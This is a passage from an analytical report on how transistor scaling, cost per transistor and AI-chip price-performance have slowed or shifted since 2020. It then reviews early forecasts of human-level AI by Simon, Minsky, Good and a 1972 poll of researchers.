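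Most of the projected gain comes from shorter cells. The gate pitch contributes a factor of only 48/39 ≈ 1.2, while the cell height contributes 132/50 ≈ 2.6. Within the height factor, imec's cells go from six tracks to three, which gives a factor of 2, and the tracks go from 22 nm to about 17 nm apart, which gives another 1.3. If the number of tracks stayed at six, density would take almost nineteen years to double.

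Reducing cell height can increase density only to a limited extent, like removing the wasted space that Moore expected to run out in 1975. Once cells are three tracks high, designers cannot halve the number of tracks many more times. Extending imec's curve beyond 2038 would require another source of density, such as several layers of cells.

Footprint is only a proxy for density. Cells differ in width, designers can't fill a chip completely with logic, and manufacturers don't always match imec's dimensions. Intel's 18A cells are at least 160 nm tall, which gives a footprint of 8,000 square nanometres, about a quarter more than imec's figure for the same generation.

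Wire spacing alone is an even worse guide. The closest wires in a chip from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC are 32.5 nm apart, tighter than in Intel's 18A, yet the SMIC chip's transistor density is 38% lower (James, 2026, *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*). This is probably partly because Intel moved the power wires to the back of the wafer, which lets it space the wires on the front more loosely.

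TSMC's stated gains are similar to imec's projections. Its 2 nm process fits about 15% more transistors into a given area than N3E, the version of the 3 nm process that most customers use. The 15% figure is for a chip with 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals. For logic alone, the gain is up to 20%.

Including the previous generation gives a longer record. Patel and Ahmad put the density gain from 5 nm to N3E at about 30% for a mixed chip and 56% for logic in a favourable design. Between early 2020 and late 2025, a mixed chip therefore became 1.3 × 1.15 ≈ 1.5 times denser, a doubling every nine or ten years. Logic became at most 1.56 × 1.2 ≈ 1.9 times denser, a doubling every six years.

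These figures may still overstate the progress. TSMC said its 5 nm process would make logic 1.84 times denser than before, but Patel and Ahmad put the real figure closer to 1.52.

Forecasts that density would stop growing near 2020 were wrong, but Colwell and others who forecast an end to the two-year doubling were right. Colwell expected the doubling to end around the "7 nm" and "5 nm" nodes, and all the figures above showing slower growth come after 5 nm.

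### The stall in on-chip memory

Mixed chips gained less than pure logic because their memory hardly shrank. Processors keep the data they use most often in static random-access memory (SRAM). A high-density SRAM cell, which stores one bit, took up 0.027 square micrometres in TSMC's 7 nm process and 0.021 in its 5 nm process. The first 3 nm version reduced this by only 5%, and a later version, N3E, went back to 0.021. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) described memory scaling as having collapsed while logic stayed more or less on its historical trend.

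The 2 nm process did not reverse this. The engineering papers of February 2025 again gave a memory cell area of 0.021 square micrometres, for both TSMC's process and Intel's 18A (LaPedus 2025, *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*). An earlier report, Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, had said that the 2 nm cells would be considerably smaller.

TSMC nevertheless fitted about 10% more memory into each square millimetre, reaching 38.1 megabits, by using fewer of the circuits that read and write the memory cells. The new transistors leak less relative to the current they carry when switched on, so up to 512 cells can share one of the wires that connect them to those circuits, instead of 256.

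Little room remains for this improvement. Jones found that the cells filled 67.5% of a memory block at 7 nm. At 2 nm the same calculation gives 38.1 × 0.021 ≈ 80%. Even if engineers could remove every supporting circuit, which is impossible, density would rise by only 25%. Any larger gain would require smaller cells or more than one layer of them.

Memory cells reached this limit before logic because they depend on closely matched transistors. As Dayo, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Future of Memory*, an SRAM cell holds its bit in a pair of small circuits that reinforce each other's state. As transistors approach atomic dimensions, small manufacturing differences unbalance the pair and make the stored bit less reliable. Logic is less affected because each gate in a chain restores the signal to a clean 1 or 0. Lower operating voltages also make the balance in a memory cell harder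 to keep, according to Li, Abdurraman and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Memory Specialization*.

Brooks illustrates the limit of shrinking with piles of sand. If a circuit only has to detect whether there is a pile on the table, engineers can keep halving the pile until one grain remains. Brooks thought chips had reached the last grain, but this was premature for logic, which has become denser since 2020. The analogy fits memory better, although problems start well before the last grain, when piles that should be equal begin to differ in size.

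The stall limits density gains for the whole chip because the parts that don't shrink take up a growing share of it. Suppose logic takes up half a chip and its density doubles while nothing else changes. The chip's area falls from 1 to 0.75, so overall density rises by only a third. Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher* points out that the same amount of memory takes up a larger share of the chip at each new node. None of the forecasts of an end near 2020 singled out on-chip memory, although that date fits memory better than any other part of the chip.

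### Transistors per chip

Moore's law in its 1975 form is about the number of components on a chip, which is density multiplied by area. The best recent evidence comes from *What's next for computing?* (2026) by Jonathan Koomey, who researches the energy use of computers. Koomey's firm and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a database of processors and used it to plot the number of transistors on central processors from 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles every two years. Koomey concludes that "Moore's law is definitely slowing".

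The graph shows geometric means, which a few enormous chips cannot raise very far, so it is good evidence about typical processors and the industry as a whole. But in 1975 Moore looked at the most complex chips, and a plot of each year's most complex chip could show a different slope. The graph also leaves out graphics processors, which are among the largest chips.

A manufacturer can make up for slower growth in density by making chips larger. TSMC expected its shipments of chips over 500 square millimetres to grow sixfold between 2022 and 2026, according to SemiWiki. But larger chips can't restore the old rate for long. Between early 2020 and late 2025, doubling every two years would have multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about 6.7. Density grew by a factor of 1.5, so chip area would have had to grow 4.5-fold. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once,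 and the biggest chips have already reached that limit.

Beyond that size, companies put several pieces of silicon in one package. In 2022 AMD bonded a separate layer of memory on top of a processor. The number of transistors per chip depends on whether this counts as one chip or two, so forecasters now need to specify whether they mean a single piece of silicon or everything in the package. The number on a single piece of silicon is still rising, but it no longer doubles every two years. The number per package can keep doubling at that rate for longer, at a higher cost.

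### Cost per transistor

The dispute over cost is about whether density still rises more than wafer prices. Patel and Ahmad argued in December 2022 that Moore's law was "now dead in economic terms". They estimated that an N3E wafer cost about 35% more than a 5 nm one. A design that gets the full 56% density gain has about 15% more transistors per dollar, which they called the weakest improvement for a major process in over fifty years. A typical mixed chip gains only 30%, so each transistor costs about 4% more (1.35 / 1.3 ≈ 1.04).

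The result is worse for memory. If the cell stays the same size and the wafer costs 35% more, each bit also costs 35% more. Dayo and colleagues likewise found that the cost per byte of on-chip memory has flattened, and that the cost of the separate chips used for main memory has been flat for more than a decade.

For the 2 nm generation, the answer depends on wafer prices that the companies don't publish. A widely repeated figure for TSMC is $30,000 per wafer. Jones, whose firm models chip costs, estimated that 3 nm wafers sold for less than $20,000. If both figures were right, a 2 nm wafer would cost over 50% more than a 3 nm wafer for 15% more density, and each transistor would cost at least 30% more. Jones doubted the $30,000 figure. Before the 3 nm process entered production, customers had insisted that its wafers would cost $20,000 to $25,000, but they turned out to cost thousands of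 dollars less than $20,000.

The break-even point is a 15% price increase, so a 2 nm wafer would have to cost less than $23,000 to make transistors cheaper. The Japanese start-up Rapidus plans to charge around $20,000 when it launches its own 2 nm process in 2027, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC*. That might make transistors cheaper if Rapidus matches TSMC's density and share of working chips. TSMC reportedly plans to raise its own prices by up to 10% in 2027 (TechSpot, *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*).

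These are prices, which can rise because of strong demand even when manufacturing costs fall. They also leave out chip design costs, which have risen with each node and which only products with large sales can recover.

The industry's own target for reducing the cost of a given circuit has also dropped, from 30–35% per generation in the 2016 IRDS to 15% in the 2020 edition. The last ITRS roadmap forecast that costs would stop falling around 2021. That now looks close to correct for typical chips, but it was at least one generation too early for the densest logic.

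### The speed of a single core

The speed of one processor core depends on its clock speed and on how much work it does in each cycle. Clock speeds stopped growing rapidly in the mid-2000s, so scaling in this sense ended about fifteen years before 2020.

Smaller improvements have continued. TSMC states that circuits run 10 to 15% faster in its 2 nm process than in N3E at the same power. The 3 nm generation was about 12% faster than 5 nm. Together, the two steps make circuits 23 to 29% faster over five and a half years, or 4 to 5% a year. Under Dennard scaling, two generations would have nearly doubled the speed (1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 2). Processor designers can add to these gains by getting more work done in each clock cycle, but they also have to share the chip's power among many cores.

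The roadmap's speed forecasts became much more pessimistic. For circuits slowed by their wiring, the 2020 edition replaced the earlier 9% gain in speed per generation with a 6% gain until 2025 and an average loss of 1% over the whole period to 2034. It projected that clock speeds would rise from 3.1 gigahertz in 2020 to 3.5 in 2025, then fall to 2.9 by 2034. The main cause is that a wire's resistance rises very steeply below a certain width, so signals take longer to arrive even when the transistors switch faster.

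Heat has also become harder to manage. The 2020 edition lowered the projected energy saving per switching event from 36% to 11% with each generation. Doubling the number of gates at the old switching rate would then take about 1.8 times as much power (2 × 0.89) instead of 1.3 times. If designers kept the power per unit of area constant, the average clock speed in 2034 would be only 0.8 gigahertz.

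Kaku's forecast that new computers would be hardly faster than old ones therefore fits a single core better than anything else on the chip, but that slowdown had begun several years before he made the forecast. Software that can divide its work among many cores or run on specialised chips has kept getting faster, though *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that gains in graphics processors have generally come with higher prices and energy use.

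### Whether Moore's law is dead

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead in September 2022 and pointed to the rising price of wafers. Within days Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, insisted it was alive. Both could be right, because Huang was talking about cost per transistor and Gelsinger about the number of transistors, including those in packages that combine several pieces of silicon.

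Another argument that Moore's law has ended is that progress has slowed. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) pointed out that Intel took five years, from 2014 to 2019, to move from its 14 nm process to its 10 nm process, a step that had normally taken two years. They concluded that future performance gains would have to come mainly from better software, better algorithms and specialised hardware. Koomey, who cites them, also sees room for improvement in these areas.

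There is a strong case for caring about the rate. If Moore's law meant only that density would keep rising, a gain of 1% a year would satisfy it. The law was useful because it was so regular. Brooks describes how a computer designer could look up how much memory would fit on a board two years later and choose the other parts to match. Someone who planned on a doubling every two years would expect density after 13 years to be about 28 times what imec projects.

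Chipmakers can reply that critics have previously mistaken the end of one method for the end of progress. Every recent process has been denser than the last, and imec has specific designs for five more generations. Moore himself lengthened the doubling time from one year to two in 1975, and people still called it Moore's law. By late 2023 Gelsinger had conceded that the doubling time was closer to three years.

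Investment has not dried up either, which is how Colwell most feared scaling would end. TSMC planned to start increasing production at five 2 nm factories in 2026, the fastest expansion in its history, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). Demand for AI chips has so far made expensive factories worth building even though each generation brings a smaller improvement.

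The comparison with 1975 is the weakest part of this reply. Moore announced the slower rate in advance and gave his reasons, so anyone could check it against the next decade of chips. If the doubling time is lengthened after the industry misses it, the law can never be wrong. A three-year doubling is also faster than TSMC's density figures since 2020. It would give a factor of 20 by 2038, while imec's footprints give 3.2. In its 1975 sense, Moore's law no longer describes transistor density or the typical processor, though the chipmakers are right that density is still increasing.

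Colwell and the roadmap engineers disagreed about whether stacked transistors would count as a continuation of the law. The question matters less than it seemed to in 2015, because imec expects stacking to begin with A7, a generation that its figures show as only about 1.2 times as dense as the one before. Counting stacked transistors would therefore not bring back the two-year doubling.

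## How computing forecasts were revised as chip designs changed

As transistors began shrinking more slowly, forecasters began to project how much work a whole computer could do. A chip roadmap from 2026 therefore covers different quantities from one published in 2005, even where both refer to "Moore's law".

### From transistor size to system performance

Processor speed was the first measure to lose importance. In 2011 the National Research Council pointed out that the speed of a single task was no longer all that mattered. A data centre handling many small requests can finish more of them per second, using less power, with many slow processors than with a few fast ones. Shalf (2020), in *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law*, went further and described Moore's law itself as a doubling of performance and functionality about every two years within a fixed cost, power and area. Moore's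 1975 forecast was about the number of components, whereas a chip with no extra transistors could satisfy Shalf's version if a better design made it twice as fast.

The roadmaps changed in the same direction. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reported that the last ITRS roadmap, released that year, forecast that transistor density would keep rising after 2021 because manufacturers would layer transistors vertically. Its successor, IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Update More Moore* (2020), starts from the needs of products, such as more performance at constant power density for large computers and more performance at constant energy and cost for phones. It then projects how many processor cores will fit on a chip of 80 square millimetres and how much calculation they can do, both at full clock speed and at the lower speed that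 cooling allows.

IEEE also adopted a new shorthand for chip generations. For example, G42M20T2 means a gate pitch of 42 nm, a minimum wire spacing of 20 nm and two tiers of circuits. The 2020 edition of its roadmap forecast that engineers would have no room to shrink circuits in two dimensions after 2031 and would have to stack whole circuits on top of one another.

imec also turned to stacking, but its dates slipped. In imec's *CFET to complete the nanosheet family in the logic technology roadmap*, its engineers expected stacked transistors towards the end of the 2020s. They now expect them in about 2033, and imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* explains that the stacked structure is much harder to manufacture than a single layer. More distant generations have slipped further. According to Bits&Chips, imec once planned to reach a generation called A2 by 2036, with a new generation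 every two to two and a half years. A later version, reported by Wccftech, gives 2043.

Demand from AI was one reason for looking beyond the transistor. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* gives imec's estimate that the computation needed for machine learning was doubling about every six months. At that rate it would grow 16-fold in two years, compared with a doubling under Moore's law. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that imec now assesses designs by the computing density, energy efficiency, heat and memory of the whole system. One of imec's proposals, which Semiconductor Engineering's *CMOS 2.0* calls "both straightforward and radical", is to make the layers of a chip separately, each with the process that suits it best, and bond them together.

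The new forecasts predict system performance, which buyers care about more than gate pitch, so they are more useful but also harder to check. Anyone with a good enough microscope can measure a gate pitch, but performance depends on the program, the number format and how well the software suits the chip. A forecaster who doesn't specify these in advance can later choose the ones that make the forecast look best.

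### How chips did more with similar transistors

Most of the improvement was in multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, spend most of their time doing this. Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications and about as many additions. Most of these steps do not depend on each other's results, so a chip can do many at once.

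Graphics processors (GPUs) already worked this way, because they had to calculate the colours of many pixels at once. A central processor has relatively few large cores, and much of each core's circuitry predicts what the program will do next. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units, and groups of them apply the same instruction to different numbers. Having many units helps only if the work can be split among them, as almost all of matrix multiplication can. If 1% of a program has to run in sequence, 64 processors make it 1/(0.01 + 0.99/64) ≈ 39 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 100 times faster.

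Circuits built specifically for matrix arithmetic save much of the energy that general-purpose processors spend on handling instructions. In a general-purpose processor, fetching and interpreting an instruction takes at least ten times as much energy as a simple addition. In Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which the company has used since 2015, a single instruction drives a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers. Numbers pass from one multiplier to the next, so the chip does 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle without fetching a number again each time it is used. On Google's own neural networks, the first TPU was about 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor. Nvidia later added smaller matrix circuits to its GPUs.

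Designers also used fewer bits for each number. Scientific programs usually store each number in 64 or 32 bits, but neural networks tolerate rounding errors, so AI chips moved to 16 bits, then 8, and recently 4. Multiplying two n-bit whole numbers by the ordinary method takes n² one-bit products, so halving the number of bits cuts the multiplier circuit to about a quarter of its size. It also halves the data the chip has to move. But a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, and two more halvings would leave a single bit, so little more can be gained this way.

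Faster arithmetic doesn't help if the processor has to wait for data. Manufacturers therefore stack memory chips, connect them with wires that run vertically through the silicon, and put the stack beside the processor in the same package. Thousands of short connections replace a much smaller number of long ones across a circuit board, so more data arrives each second and each bit takes less energy to move.

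Putting several processor chips in one package gets round the limit on how large a single chip can be. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, on sale since late 2024, joins two very large chips that software can treat as one. Smaller chips also waste less silicon. If a wafer has 0.1 random defects per square centimetre, about 45% of 8 cm² chips will have none (e^−0.8), compared with 82% of 2 cm² chips (e^−0.2). The manufacturer can discard the bad chips before assembling the package. But data takes more time and energy to pass between chips than within one. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* describes how imec would split chips further and move on-chip memory, which has almost stopped shrinking, into its own layer.

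### Gains from better software

In their 2020 paper, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues used better software to make a program that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices run more than 60,000 times as fast on the same computer. They started with a simple version in Python, which is convenient for programmers but slow to run. Rewriting it in C, which a compiler translates into machine instructions beforehand, made it 47 times faster. Speed then rose about 7-fold from dividing the work among the processor's cores, about 20-fold from reusing data in fast memory, and about 9-fold from vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once.

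Few programs have that much room for improvement. Leiserson told MIT CSAIL Alliances, "You're not going to see that on most applications." The starting point was also unusually slow, since few people would multiply large matrices in plain Python. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, gives timings for a version of the exercise taught at MIT. The Python program took 21,042 seconds, the best hand-tuned program 0.39 seconds, and Intel's ready-made library 0.41 seconds, so anyone using the library already had nearly the whole gain. The tuned program ran at 42% of the computer's theoretical peak, so further tuning could have made it at most 2.4 times faster.

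A comparison between two computers is better evidence that software now matters more. Schardl ran one of the intermediate programs on a newer machine with about 5.5 times the peak speed, but the running time fell only from 1.30 seconds to 1.09. The program did not use vector instructions, which account for most of that peak. A version rewritten for the new machine took 0.05 seconds. Until the mid-2000s, old programs ran faster on each new processor unchanged. Now users may learn little from a correct forecast of peak chip speed about how fast their own programs will run until someone rewrites them.

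### What a dollar of AI hardware buys

In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how much performance buyers of AI chips got for their money. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it combined sales estimates, prices and specifications for 24 chips:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

Chips that attract more spending count for more. Epoch AI measured performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. But halving the length of the numbers can shrink a multiplier circuit by more than half, so this adjustment may not remove all the benefit of shorter formats.

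After adjusting for inflation, Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the twelve quarters and found that performance per dollar grew about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Measured from the first quarter to the last, it rose 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year. Three years cover few chip generations, so the estimate would change if a new one arrived six months earlier or later.

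The average also depends on who buys the chips. Until early 2025, about a tenth of the spending went to the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US limits on exports to China. It offered about a third of the performance per dollar of the H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023. By the end of 2025, Epoch AI recorded no spending on the H20, which raised the average without any chip getting better. Google's and Amazon's chips look especially cheap because Epoch AI priced them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. The performance figures are also theoretical peaks, which real programs don't reach.

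A longer comparison gives almost the same rate. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's GB300, sold from 2025, has roughly 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold, which is 5.2 doublings in nine years, or one every 1.7 years. The P100 has about 15 billion transistors and the GB300's processor has 208 billion. The extra transistors account for a factor of about 14 in performance if each does as much work as before, and other changes in design and speed account for a similar factor.

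Older data suggest a slower trend, so progress may have sped up, but the evidence for this is weak. In an earlier study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or 33% growth a year. For the 26 models that AI researchers commonly used, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with a 95% interval of 1.54 to 3.13 that includes the newer estimate of 1.7 years. Both older figures are for 32-bit arithmetic, but the 91 GPUs with 16-bit data gave a similar doubling time of about 2.3 years. The earlier study also did not weight chips by sales.

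They also allow a test of "Huang's law", the claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. At that rate, performance would have risen about 330-fold between the P100 and the GB300. The actual factor of 200 is fairly close, and it would be larger without the adjustment for shorter numbers. Huang's law therefore predicted performance per chip well, but it would have been much too high as a forecast of performance per dollar because chips became much more expensive.

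### Cheaper computing and higher spending

The total computing power of AI chips has grown much faster than performance per dollar, because companies have also spent far more. Adding up the quarterly figures from Epoch AI separates the two causes:

| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar (2023 = 1) | Computing power sold (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
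| 2024 | $120 billion | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 2.4 | 11.9 |

The computing power sold in a year grew almost twelvefold between 2023 and 2025, as spending rose by a factor of 5 and performance per dollar by a factor of 2.4. Most of the growth in 2024 came from spending, which tripled while performance per dollar rose by less than a quarter. In 2025 performance per dollar contributed more, rising by a factor of 1.9 compared with 1.6 for spending.

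These figures are for annual sales, and the total in existence grows at a different rate. The combined computing power of all chips sold since the start of 2023 was 3.5 times as high at the end of 2025 as a year earlier. That figure excludes older chips and doesn't adjust for chips that owners have retired or not yet installed.

Treating the twelvefold growth as technical progress would greatly overstate how fast chips were improving. Growth through spending is also limited. If spending rose fivefold again in two years, it would reach about $1 trillion a year, and another fivefold rise would bring it to almost $5 trillion. Forecasts of total computing power therefore depend partly on how much investors and customers will pay.

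### Kurzweil's successor to flat chips

Kurzweil had forecast that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper and that three-dimensional molecular computing would replace flat silicon chips before 2020. Kurzweil (2007) called this technology the "sixth paradigm" of computing. He said that the idea had become a mainstream view among engineers and that a circuit made from carbon nanotubes was due on the market the next year. He also said that price-performance in electronics doubled every year.

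The exponential trend continued after flat chips were expected to reach their limit, though at a slower rate. Doubling every year from 2007 to 2025 would have made computing about 260,000 times cheaper. Combining the 2.46-year doubling time up to 2016 with the 37-fold gain since then gives a factor of about 470, which is only a rough figure because the two measures differ. Multiplying it by another four, for the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, would still leave it about 140 times below the gain from yearly doubling.

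The gains are also narrower than Kurzweil's phrase "price performance in electronics" suggests. They apply to work that a chip can divide among thousands of arithmetic units. Better manufacturing has sped up programs that must run on a single core by only a few per cent a year.

Molecular computers have not replaced silicon as forecast, and the AI chips companies bought in 2025 still have their transistors side by side on a flat surface. imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* keeps silicon until at least the A3 generation, in the late 2030s, and then moves to sheets of other materials a few atoms thick. Wccftech puts the first use of these materials in 2043, more than twenty years after Kurzweil's date.

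Kurzweil was partly right that chips would become three-dimensional. Manufacturers now stack memory chips and sometimes put memory on top of processors, although they still use conventional silicon. Specialised parallel chips kept computing power growing when smaller transistors no longer could, but they were not the successor Kurzweil named. Counting them afterwards as his new paradigm would make that part of the forecast impossible to disprove. Colwell's 2013 list of stacked chips, better software and specialised circuits was much closer to what the industry did.

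## Early forecasts of human-level AI and what their failure shows

Engineers can measure what chip forecasts predict, such as a gate pitch, but nobody had built a human-level AI when forecasters wrote about it, and they have defined it in several ways. The AI of 2026 is close to human level by some of these definitions and still clearly short of it by others.

### What "human-level" has meant

The most demanding definition, and one of the oldest, comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker. In 1965 he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the definition in a study of early AI forecasts written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Good cared about this level because he thought such a machine could design a better one, and progress would then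 become explosive.

Recent surveys of AI researchers define "high-level machine intelligence" as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines have to beat only ordinary workers at each task, but the tasks include physical work as well as thinking. Other surveys use the same term for something easier. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a survey of the public, uses it for machines that outperform the median person at almost all tasks that are "economically relevant today". Fixing the list of tasks at the date of the survey keeps the target from moving as the economy changes.

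Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. It doesn't have to outperform anyone, cost less than a worker or do manual labour.

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines.

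In some fields, the AI of 2026 is far ahead of most people. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) mention progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. They tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 sets of four similar questions. At least three out of four people had answered the original question in each set correctly, and at least one earlier model had got it wrong.

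The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter test: how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a set four times. The five models averaged 86%. A single person answered the original questions correctly 91% of the time. Nobody gave people the stricter test, but a person with that accuracy and independent errors who answered the four questions in a set once each would get them all right only about 69% of the time (0.91⁴).

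Inconsistency alone therefore doesn't mean the models are below human level. Their types of mistakes are more informative. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, and the models did especially badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which are among the easiest tasks for people. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

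| Definition | What the machine must do | The AI of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity | Not met, because of errors in perception |
| Researcher surveys | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers, without help | Not met, for the same reason |
| GovAI | Beat the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks | Probably not met, since many of these tasks are physical |
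| Legg's minimal AGI | Do the kinds of thinking people typically can | Arguable; close on short questions |

### The famous forecasts

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and another would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". Only the chess forecast has a clear test. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so it took forty years, four times as long as Simon predicted.

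Chess was also a poor milestone. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intellect. Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, an ability that was of little use for anything else. Someone who correctly forecast the 1997 chess victory and expected human-level AI soon after would still have been wrong by decades.

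In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this was a forecast of human-level AI, because in the same passage people still operate earth-moving equipment, provide some services and maintain the automated systems. Simon expected people to keep these jobs because of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine is ten times as good as a person at accounting and twice as good at gardening. If machines are scarce, it makes sense to use them for accounting and hire people for gardening, although the machines are better at both. So Simon didn't expect people to run out of work, but he did predict that machines would be able to do any work people can do, and that prediction had proved wrong by 1980.

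Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. No outcome could have proved this wrong, because he said "may". Minsky was firmer in 1967, when he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He didn't define a generation or say how many compartments would count as few. If a generation is thirty years, the forecast failed in 1997. The AI of 2026 fits the description much better, and a generous judge might say that the forecast came true after about twice the predicted wait.

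Good's forecasts are easier to check because they contain numbers. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. Three years later he gave 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Building one with the potential of a human baby would then only require spending many times more, and one with the potential of the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could then teach that machine to design its own successor.

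In 1965 Good considered an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" before the end of the century. He therefore gave it a probability above 50%, and since no such machine appeared, the forecast's Brier score is worse than 0.25. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 estimate. There was still no such machine by 2004, so Good was both too early and too confident.

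| Forecast | Expected date | Actual wait ÷ predicted wait |
|---|---|---|
| Simon (1957): computer chess champion | 1967 | 4.0 |
| Simon (1960): machines able to do any work | 1980 | At least 3.3 |
| Good (1962): machine that starts explosive progress | 1978 | At least 4.0 |
| Minsky (1967): few areas of intellect left to people | About 1997 | About 2, or more on a strict reading |
| Good (1970): ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | At least 2.3 |

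The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In a November 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a robot in California, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context.

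Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust Darrach, who misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach also suggested that the robot could explore the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's denial doesn't prove on its own that he was misquoted, since he had a motive to disown a failed forecast. But the article has so many errors that the quotation shouldn't count in his forecasting record.

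### What other researchers expected

Many of their colleagues were less optimistic. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which components work in groups and no single component has an easily described job. This is a fair description of neural networks, which now do both tasks, although they run on ordinary digital chips. In 1963 he expected no spectacular results from imitating nerve cells within a decade or two, and thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". He gave no date for such machines, so nobody can score that forecast, but his account of the obstacle was better than Simon's or Minsky's.

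The optimists also failed to persuade some outsiders. When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Most early AI papers contain no such forecast, so a few bold quotations are a poor guide to what the field believed.

A poll from 1972 is a better guide. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports how long 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI thought it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. About 27% said twenty years or less, 32% said between twenty and fifty years, and 42% said more than fifty (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) presents the results in a table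 and likewise describes machines as "still remote" from the complexity of human thought.

Little is known about how the poll was run. *Michie Survey*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, says it is unclear whether Michie conducted it himself. Michie presented the answers only as "samples of subjective opinion", and nobody seems to have asked how confident the respondents were. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, infers from the graph that respondents could choose from only five answers. The median answer was 2022 if the middle group picked "fifty years" because no other option was closer to their estimate, but about 2014 if their real estimates were spread evenly between twenty and fifty years.

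When Grace wrote in 2015, almost three quarters of the answers given in 1972 could still have been right. By 2026 that had fallen to 42%, because the fifty-year forecasts ran out in 2022 without a machine at the adult human level. Those forecasts may not have missed by much, though. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, it will have taken only 1.16 times as long as they predicted. The most popular answer, more than fifty years, could still be right, but it was the safest because it had no upper limit.

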